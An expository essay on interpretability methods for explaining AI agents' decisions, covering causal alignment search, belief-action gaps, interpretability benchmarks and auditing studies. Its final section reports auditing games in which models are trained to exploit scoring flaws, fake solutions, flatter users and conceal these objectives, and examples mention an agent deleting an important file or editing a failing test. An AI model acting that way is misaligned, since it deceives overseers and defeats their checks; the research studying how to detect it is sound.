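Researchers also started with features because decisions have no comparable unit that can be extracted in bulk. Features are convenient units because researchers can count them, find the same one in many different inputs, identify them without labels, and change their strength to see the effect.

Features don't fully meet the first of these conditions, since the number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by a first. Latents in a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Another test showed that dictionaries also leave features out. Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders may be useful, and suggest choosing the dictionary size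 that suits the task. A unit for decisions would only have to meet the condition about as well as features do.

At least four things could serve as the unit of a decision: a direction that pushes the model toward an action, a variable in a simple causal model of the choice, a sentence of the model's reasoning, and a combination of the agent's beliefs, values and actions.

### A variable and its role in the choice

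A feature's label describes when the feature is active, while a causal variable also has a role in producing the output. For the toy agent that acts only if the user is in a hurry and the action can be undone, "the user is in a hurry" is a variable, and the AND rule describes its role. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model like this rule faithfully describes a neural network. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model should always have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

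Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, turned this idea into a search method called distributed alignment search:

1. Propose a causal model, with its variables and the rule that connects them to the output.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. In the base run, replace the part of the activation that supposedly carries one variable with the same part from the source run.
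4. Check whether the output is what the causal model predicts for that swap.
5. Leave the network as it is, but adjust the choice of "part" by gradient descent until the predictions come true as often as possible.

The swap is a form of patching. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output.

The "part" doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show why with a tiny network that computes AND, which is also the toy agent's rule. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the user is in a hurry and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the action can be undone. The network computes

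$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

and the agent acts if $o$ is above zero. If both conditions hold, $h$ is (0.60, 1.28) and $o$ is 0.08, so it acts. In every other case $o$ is negative and it asks.

In a base run where the user is not in a hurry but the action can be undone, $h = (-0.34,\ 0.94)$. According to the AND rule, switching on the hurry should make the agent act. Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron represents the hurry, and copies in its value of 0.60 from the run where both conditions hold. Then $o = 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the agent still asks and the AND rule looks wrong.

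But the network has only rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating back gives coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the researcher swaps the first of those instead, $h$ becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the agent acts, as predicted. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation $R$:

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_{\text{rest}}\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{var}}\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{var}}$ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_{\text{rest}}$ keeps all the others.

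In a larger test, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. One hypothesis was that the network first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. The search found subspaces in the first layer that fit this hypothesis on every swap, while no assignment of whole neurons did better than 73 percent. A rival hypothesis, that the network only carries forward the identity of the first object, scored near chance, 50 percent, which shows that the search can be used to reject a hypothesis as well as support one.

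A subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a subspace with a perfect score for the variable "the first word implies the second", but a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into a representation of each word. At that layer the model had apparently stored the two words side by side rather than worked out how they were related. In the same way, a subspace that an investigator labels "this deletion is unauthorized" might hold only the name of the file and the user's instructions. One reason for such mistakes, according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), is that the score compares outputs and ignores the variables and mechanisms of the causal model.

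A causal variable can be similar to a feature. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders and alignment search both produce linear features. Alignment search finds directions that change the output in a predicted way, while sparse autoencoders find directions that reconstruct the activation.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) sets up a direct test of choice in models that control robots. The test is meant to separate the information that determines which object the model selects from the information that determines where it reaches. Suppose a cup and a ball trade places between two runs, and the robot is told to pick up the cup in both. Swapping the variable for the object's identity between the runs should leave the robot reaching for the cup, while swapping the variable for its location should send the robot to the ball.

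The drawback is that someone has to propose the variables first, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The original method also required a manual search for the number of dimensions a variable occupies, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number during training. Some researchers want to find variables without proposing them first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) is one attempt, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) contrasts such work with alignment search, which fits one proposed model at a time. If one of these unsupervised methods worked on large models, causal variables would no longer have to be proposed in advance, which is the advantage that made dictionaries so popular.

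### A search that can fit almost anything

A good score is informative only if a wrong hypothesis would have scored badly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered searches that may use any invertible transformation, not only a rotation. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task.

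The main assumption is that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A powerful enough transformation can therefore recover the input from the activation and compute the output the hypothesis predicts. It can then produce an activation that leads to that output, so the network only has to pass along a result the transformation has already computed.

Experiments with a neural network as the transformation tested a simple algorithm for the choice between Mary and John. The algorithm scored 100 percent on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

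One reply to this result is that the fit was shallow, since it failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The other is that researchers can allow only linear transformations. In the same experiments, these scored nearly perfectly only once the language model had finished training, and their scores tracked the model's real ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a defense of the approach, states that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although other researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks.

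Linear searches can go wrong too. A constructed example shows how. Suppose an agent's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a hurried user and −1 for a relaxed one, and nothing later in the network reads it. The second makes the agent act if it is above zero, and it is −0.5 for both users, so the agent always asks. A researcher who believes that hurry makes the agent act searches for a direction to swap, and finds the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping along $v$ from a hurried run into a relaxed one gives

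$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + v\,\big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big) = (-1,\,-0.5) + (1,\,1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

and the agent acts. The swap makes hurry look like a cause of acting, but the network never uses the hurry. The diagonal joins a direction that only tells users apart to an unrelated direction that controls the action.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a parasite feature and reports two in real language models. In Pythia-1B, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject could control, through one subspace, whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one in ordinary use. The mistake is harmless here because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether a verb is singular or plural.

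The second case is more worrying, because other researchers had proposed the variable in good faith. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the ones column to the tens column. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search with slightly more freedom than a rotation found a subspace that seemed to hold the carried one. Swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the subspace only lowered the model's accuracy on such sums from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1 percent. The same method could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry wouldn't do.

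Sutter and colleagues accept that deletion alone is inconclusive, since other components may compensate. They also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that controlled the output. These directions could line up for the grammatical number of the subject, a variable the model does use, but they were perpendicular for the two parasites.

Olah's worry about the dog-head detector therefore applies to swaps as well as probes. Researchers should treat a successful swap as a first result, then delete the subspace, try unfamiliar inputs and test rival hypotheses.

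### Beliefs, values and choices

Decision theory offers a different way to divide up a choice. An agent that deleted an important file may have thought the file was temporary. Or it may have known what the file was and cared more about finishing the task. A third possibility is that it knew what the file was and preferred to keep it, but deleted it anyway.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the three parts separately in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The grid has 142 possible states, and the researchers recorded 200 attempts with 3,194 decisions.

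They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door, which together give a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$. They inferred its values from its behavior by fitting a function that makes the moves it chose look as attractive as possible compared with the others. Let $v(s, a)$ be the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The expected regret of an action compares it with the best action in each possible state:

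$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\Big[\max_{a'} v(s, a')\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(s, a)\big]$$

This splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(s, a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(s, a)\big], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\Big[\max_{a'} v(s, a')\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(s, a')\big]$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is the value the agent gave up by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. $I$ is the value it could have gained by learning the true state before choosing.

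Suppose an agent thinks it is in state 1 with probability 0.7 and in state 2 with probability 0.3, and can choose between two actions:

| | State 1 (0.7) | State 2 (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Action B | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

If the agent picks B, then $R = 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$ and $I = 1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6$, so $\Delta = 0.7$. The agent chose slightly badly given its beliefs, but most of the regret comes from not knowing the state. If it had picked A, $R$ would have been zero and $\Delta$ would still have been 0.6.

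Okcu and colleagues compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the action it gave when made to answer immediately. The table shows the averages over all decisions and over decisions in states absent from the probes' training data.

| | All, before reasoning | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
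| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions fit its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs became less precise. The position probe named the exact grid cell 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. They also describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the wall was there.

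The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. The value function predicted the model's moves poorly, getting 29.2 percent right before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, when guessing among four moves would get 25 percent right. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the function separately for the two conditions. Because it is fitted to make the chosen moves look best, a better fit by itself lowers $R$. The fit was better after reasoning, which may explain part of the fall in $R$.

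The estimated beliefs have a similar problem. The prompt showed the entire grid, including the agent's position, so some of the uncertainty must come from the probe. After reasoning, the position may still have been available at tokens the probe didn't read. In that case, $I$ rose because the probe got worse, not because the model's own uncertainty increased.

A further experiment in a different, four-room grid gives some independent support. When the researchers fitted the same kind of value function to the best possible moves instead of the model's moves, its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The activations therefore contained enough information to pick out good moves, whether or not the model used it. Good moves may also be easier to predict because they follow a consistent rule.

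The study covers one model and mostly one small map, where the researchers knew every state and the result of every move. Nobody could list every state of a company's computer system. The division into beliefs, values and choices still makes sense for such a system, but the formulas would need estimates that nobody knows how to make.

### When the choice settles

To follow decisions as they formed, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. If $\hat a_k$ is the move it prefers at point $k$, the commitment point is the earliest point after which the preference never changes:

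$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \ \text{ for all } k' \ge k\,\}$$

If the preferred moves were left, up, left, up, up, up, the commitment point would be the fourth move. This differs from the commitment boundary of Scalena and colleagues, which is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence. A preference can stop changing without such a jump.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, the model's preferred move changed six times on average, and the changes became gradually rarer. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice clearly in words, its preference almost always settled before the statement, typically by about 520 tokens.

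A researcher can identify the commitment point only afterward, because even when the model assigned its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 percent chance that its preference would change again.

The model's preferred move usually changed without any change in the accuracy of its answers about the grid. As it reasoned, it answered six questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of those answers was right. When the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were often correct throughout. The questions didn't cover everything relevant, though. A model can answer correctly about the walls and still miscount the steps to the key, and these questions would not detect that error.

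### Sentences and directions as units

The same study tested whether editing the reasoning can change a decision. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model assigned 60 to 67 percent probability to the move that matched the reasoning and 13 to 17 percent to the one that matched the prompt.

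Another experiment added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the sentence always switched the model's preference to the suggested move. It still did so 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in under 10 percent of cases.

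Sentences are therefore easy to intervene on. But the added sentence stated the answer, so the experiment shows that the model follows such claims, but not that its own sentences usually determine its answer. Resampling experiments such as *Thought Anchors* test that more directly.

Sentences are also easy to count, and software split these reasoning traces into 153,622 of them. They are harder to reuse across traces, because each trace contains its own sentences. Okcu and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging the activations over each sentence and sorting the averages into 12 clusters without labels. One cluster contained 14.0 percent of the sentences at commitment points, compared with 5.9 percent of sentences at similar positions elsewhere. Four clusters were more common than expected where the preferred move changed.

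This is the closest thing in the study to a bulk method for decisions, since software finds the clusters and they recur across traces. It is still far from a dictionary of reasons. The same four clusters were more common when the model switched moves, whether to a better move or a worse one, so they seem to mark switching in general. They also matched poorly with separate labels for each sentence's function.

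Directions did much worse than sentences here. When the researchers added a vector associated with a particular move to the activations of the last dozen or so reasoning tokens, the model made that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size. Replacing those tokens' entire activations with ones from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases.

The researchers could predict fairly well from those tokens how decided the model was. But that is different from which move it preferred, so it gave little reason to expect that steering at those tokens would control the move. They also had no vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't tell whether the problem was the vector or the place where they added it. Steering toward or away from a tool call worked far better in some of the tests by Esakkiraja and colleagues, so the failure here doesn't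 rule out action directions in general.

### How the candidates compare

The table scores the candidates on the four properties that make features convenient.

| Candidate | Countable | Reusable across inputs | Found without labels | Open to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature (a latent in a dictionary) | Within one dictionary | Yes | Yes | Yes, with side effects |
| Action direction | One for each action a researcher picks | Within one kind of choice | No | Works for some choices, fails for others |
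| Causal variable | As many as the hypothesis contains | Wherever the hypothesis holds | Not yet in large models | Yes, but a swap can mislead |
| Reasoning sentence | Yes | No, though clusters of sentences may be | Yes | Yes, by editing the text |
| Belief, value and choice | One set for each step | Only where the states are known | No | Untested as a unit |

None of the candidates matches the feature on all four criteria, so the argument from units is right about bulk extraction. The main obstacle is the lack of labels. Finding an action direction requires a list of actions, finding a causal variable requires a hypothesis, and estimating beliefs and values requires known states. Using sentences as the unit requires none of these, but a list of sentences doesn't by itself explain a decision.

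The argument is weaker when the goal is to explain one action. An investigator looking into a deleted file already knows the action and the alternative, and usually suspects a reason. Alignment search requires a person to supply all three, and variations on the original prompt can provide the pairs of runs. Of the four candidates, the causal variable is probably best suited to this, because it includes a rule for how the reason leads to the choice.

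A subspace that seems to represent "the user is in a hurry" may not correspond to a variable the model actually uses. An investigator who finds one needs to know how often the method produces such false findings, and the incident under investigation can't provide that rate. Researchers can estimate it only by testing the method on models whose real variables they already know.

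## Benchmarks with known answers, for features and for decisions

The third argument for starting with features is that decisions have no known answers against which to check an explanation. A reason for a decision is a claim about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Even if an investigator saves every activation from the run in which an agent deleted a file, that recording doesn't show what the agent would have done otherwise. Asking the agent only produces more text to explain. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the premise that there is usually no way to check an explanation of a model's behavior directly.

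Features have no answer key either, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really has.

### What the scores for dictionaries measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme case to show why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough to judge a dictionary. A dictionary with unlimited latents could use a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, but it would explain nothing.

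SAEBench trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds and scored them on eight measures. One measure is how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession. Another is whether swapping latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but led on five of the eight measures. For most other designs, larger dictionaries reconstructed better but separated concepts less cleanly.

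These measures need labeled examples, so they cover only concepts already labeled. Some are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of the measures and found that two failed basic checks. In one of these two, researchers train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, delete the latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears. When they deleted 500 latents, the score fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made the autoencoder worse.

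Matryoshka autoencoders had scored best on both measures that failed, so their advantage is now less certain. The broader warning about reconstruction doesn't depend on those two measures, but the alternatives to reconstruction are much less precise. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs and could confidently distinguish them on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction.

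### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this to test the usual interpretability scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random-weight copies of them.

A language model used each automated label to judge whether the marks on tokens in a passage were in the right places, and the label was scored by how well the model did. In the larger models, labels scored about as well for networks with random weights as for trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. In a control where each token got a fresh random vector every time it appeared, labels scored close to chance.

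A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained networks, but the labeling score didn't reflect this difference. That is a serious problem for anyone explaining decisions, since a reason such as "the user is in a hurry" doesn't correspond to any one word.

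In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept parts of it at or close to random values and trained the rest. The table gives the scores they highlight.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
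| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results don't mean that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. It could therefore become

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. That leaves a lot of room to learn. But a dictionary whose directions must stay so close to random ones should do clearly worse if the scores measure how well it has found the model's features, and it barely did.

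### Building the answer in

Researchers can test whether autoencoders find the correct features by creating the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real dictionaries. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. If real dictionaries miss rare features in the same way, they will be least useful for explaining unusual decisions.

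SynthSAEBench, a benchmark from 2026, makes the artificial data more realistic. It has 16,384 features, many of them arranged in trees, so that a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is. Chanin used it to test the scores in SAEBench. He built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and the gender-bias measure ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. A measure based on finding known concepts did better, but it gave almost every trained autoencoder more than 99 percent, even though their directions matched the true ones quite imperfectly.

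Synthetic data has two limits. Each artificial activation is a sparse sum of directions, the structure that dictionaries already assume, so these tests won't reveal whether a language model stores some concepts in another way. The activations also don't lead to any output, so there is no decision to explain.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, supplies the missing computation. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and Tracr translates it into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows every variable and every rule that connects them. Someone could compile the toy agent that acts only if the user is in a hurry and the action can be undone, and test whether a method recovers the rule that both conditions must hold. But these weights are not trained, and Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, so a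 method that works there may fail on a network with superposition.

InterpBench, from 2024, trains networks to implement circuits chosen in advance. The training penalizes the network if swapping activations inside the circuit doesn't have the intended effect, or if components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but people still have to design each circuit by hand, which keeps the tasks simple.

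### Two kinds of score for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network of this kind for the choice between Mary and John. It is one part of a larger benchmark with separate tracks for finding circuits and finding causal variables. Most of the benchmark uses ordinary language models, whose circuits nobody knows. For those, the circuit track scores how closely a circuit imitates the whole model:

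$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a difference between two logits. $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit patched from a contrasting prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. Suppose the whole network prefers Mary by 4, the fully patched one prefers John by 4, and the circuit prefers Mary by 2. Then $f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$. The benchmark measures this at many circuit sizes and averages the distance from 1:

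$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is a circuit containing a share $k$ of the network's connections.

In the network with the known circuit, researchers can instead check whether a method ranks the real connections above the others. The two kinds of score favor different methods, as these results for the Mary-or-John task show.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
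|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Best gradient method on the known circuit | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching found the circuits that best imitated GPT-2 small, but it did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it runs slowly, and add that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. The columns come from different networks, so they are only loosely comparable. Even so, imitating a model closely is not good evidence that a method has found the connections the model uses.

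Later entries to the benchmark improved on scores that were often already close to perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. The second team's method scored a distance of 0.04 or less (lower is better) on the Mary-or-John task in all four models, but 0.45 on a multiple-choice task in Llama 3.1 8B, where an older method had scored 0.09. A method that does well on the field's favorite task may therefore do badly on another simple choice.

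### Latents, neurons and alignment search

In MIB's other track, a researcher proposes a variable, and each method must find the part of the activation that carries it. The score is again the share of swaps that have the result the proposed causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search with methods that choose which neurons or sparse autoencoder latents to swap. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

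| Variable | Alignment search | Neurons | Latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colors | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| The carried one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| A city's language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

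Alignment search had an advantage because it could build new directions to fit the proposed variable, while the other methods could only choose among existing neurons or latents. Comparing neurons with latents is fairer because both were selected the same way. Latents did worse than neurons on all six variables, although the gap was narrower for some variables in the smaller Gemma 2 model.

This result counts against the argument that researchers need a dictionary first to supply the variables in an explanation. When researchers already had a variable in mind, dictionary latents were a worse starting point than the raw neurons they were meant to replace. However, the test doesn't measure how well dictionaries suggest variables that nobody had in mind, and it used published dictionaries that were not built for these tasks.

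The causal-variable track also has no real answer key. A low score can mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the variable. No method located the carried one well, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable. A high score is ambiguous too. One of the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found was a misleading subspace for the carried one in the same Llama model. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the competition substantially improved the scores on this track with non-linear methods. But a flexible enough non-linear search can fit almost any hypothesis, so other checks are needed to show that those gains reflect better explanations.

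For the multiple-choice questions, the proposed causal model looks up the position of the right answer in a table and then retrieves the letter at that position. With a perfect score, we could therefore explain how the model turned its choice into a letter, but not how it chose. The benchmark also leaves out examples the model gets wrong, which are the kind that an investigator of bad behavior cares about.

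### Planting a reason

Researchers can also get a known answer by planting a possible reason in an ordinary model's prompt. They add a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that the answer is probably C, and record the model's answer with and without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

Planting a hint requires no access to activations and works on a large model making a real choice. It also shows whether the model would have chosen differently without the hint, which is the comparison that matters. Researchers have used planted hints to check whether a chain of thought mentions the model's reliance on a hint, and to train models to predict how they would answer without it.

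Removal can miss a cause here, as it can with the toy agent that acts if either of two features is active. A model may follow a hint toward C even if it would have answered C without the hint. Removing the hint then leaves the answer unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the hint played no part.

Random sampling makes single cases harder still. Suppose a model answers C in 90 percent of runs with the hint and 40 percent without it. The hint clearly has an effect. But if it never pushes the model away from C, the chance that it was needed in any one of the runs that ended in C is only

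$$\frac{0.90 - 0.40}{0.90} \approx 56\%$$

The answer key is therefore exact for the average effect and uncertain for each individual choice.

The larger problem is that hints are a narrow kind of reason, since the researcher knows the one cue that might matter and the one way the answer might change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* cites a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. In auditing games, researchers use training to plant a whole behavior instead of a hint. CHIVE edits prompts to test causes that nobody planted.

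### Games with rules

Games provide a different kind of known answer. The rules determine which moves are legal, and a strong program can calculate which are good, so researchers know what a sensible plan looks like before they search for one in a network.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They used only the network that proposes a move, a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token, without the search that normally checks the move. Changing the activations on certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best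 move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

This explains more than a list of features would, because it connects a choice to the future moves it depends on. But Jenner and colleagues studied only selected positions and did not show that the network always chooses by looking ahead. The answer key shows which moves are good but not how the network chose them, and a network can also find a good move by a simple rule of thumb. So the researchers needed interventions to show that the future moves mattered.

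*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations where it would go and where it would push the boxes, and watched these plans form. When they changed the plan in the activations, the agent's behavior changed too. Its planning resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

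Language models lack several things that make this possible in chess. A future chess move has a square, so researchers know where to look for it, but a command an agent has not yet written has no position in the text. An agent also has no short list of legal moves, and no program can calculate the best next step in a company's computer system. The rhyming poem that Lindsey and colleagues studied is one of the few language cases that comes close, because the rhyme limits which words can end the line and the researchers could search for those words.

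### Whether decisions are worse off

The lack of known answers affects features as much as decisions, so it isn't a good reason to study features first. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model or the true reasons for its decisions. Researchers can build either into an artificial model, but the more realistic the model is, the less they know about its features and reasons.

Features can be scored more easily, using reconstruction error, and this made dictionaries easier to improve. But results from random and synthetic data suggest that researchers were often improving something other than the recovery of real features.

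Decisions have a different advantage, which is that an experiment can prove an explanation wrong even when nobody knows the true reason. If someone says that a deadline made an agent edit a failing test, a colleague can remove the deadline and count how often the agent still edits the test. Researchers can test single latents in a similar way by changing them, but they have no comparable experiment for whether a dictionary as a whole contains the model's real features.

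However, removing the deadline can't test claims about the model's internals. Testing those requires networks whose internal mechanisms are known in advance, and the ones researchers have built so far sort lists or choose between two names. An agent with a known internal rule for when to act and when to ask would be a much better test.

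## Whether reading features helps explain what a model chose

A direct way to test whether features are useful is to give two investigators the same model, let only one of them read its features, and compare how well they do. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2025. In most of them, the investigators try to discover what a model tends to do, but in a few they try to work out why it gave a particular response, which is much closer to explaining a decision.

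### Discovering a planted behavior

In an auditing game, some researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and others try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to AI agents. It reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning.

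Semantic search makes this success harder to interpret. Researchers in the original game could search a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so they could have found the objective with a good search, without looking inside the model. Dictionaries can help an investigator find a hidden objective, but the game doesn't show that they were necessary.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. For each behavior they used two kinds of training data, example conversations and invented documents that describe the behavior. Combining these with two methods of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned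 each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that chooses how the target's answers begin | 51.6% |
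| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On models that had learned from invented documents and the gentler training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models whose training penalized confessions directly, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

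Sparse autoencoders did help with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs on one of the models. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. But it found the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, and in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use activations.

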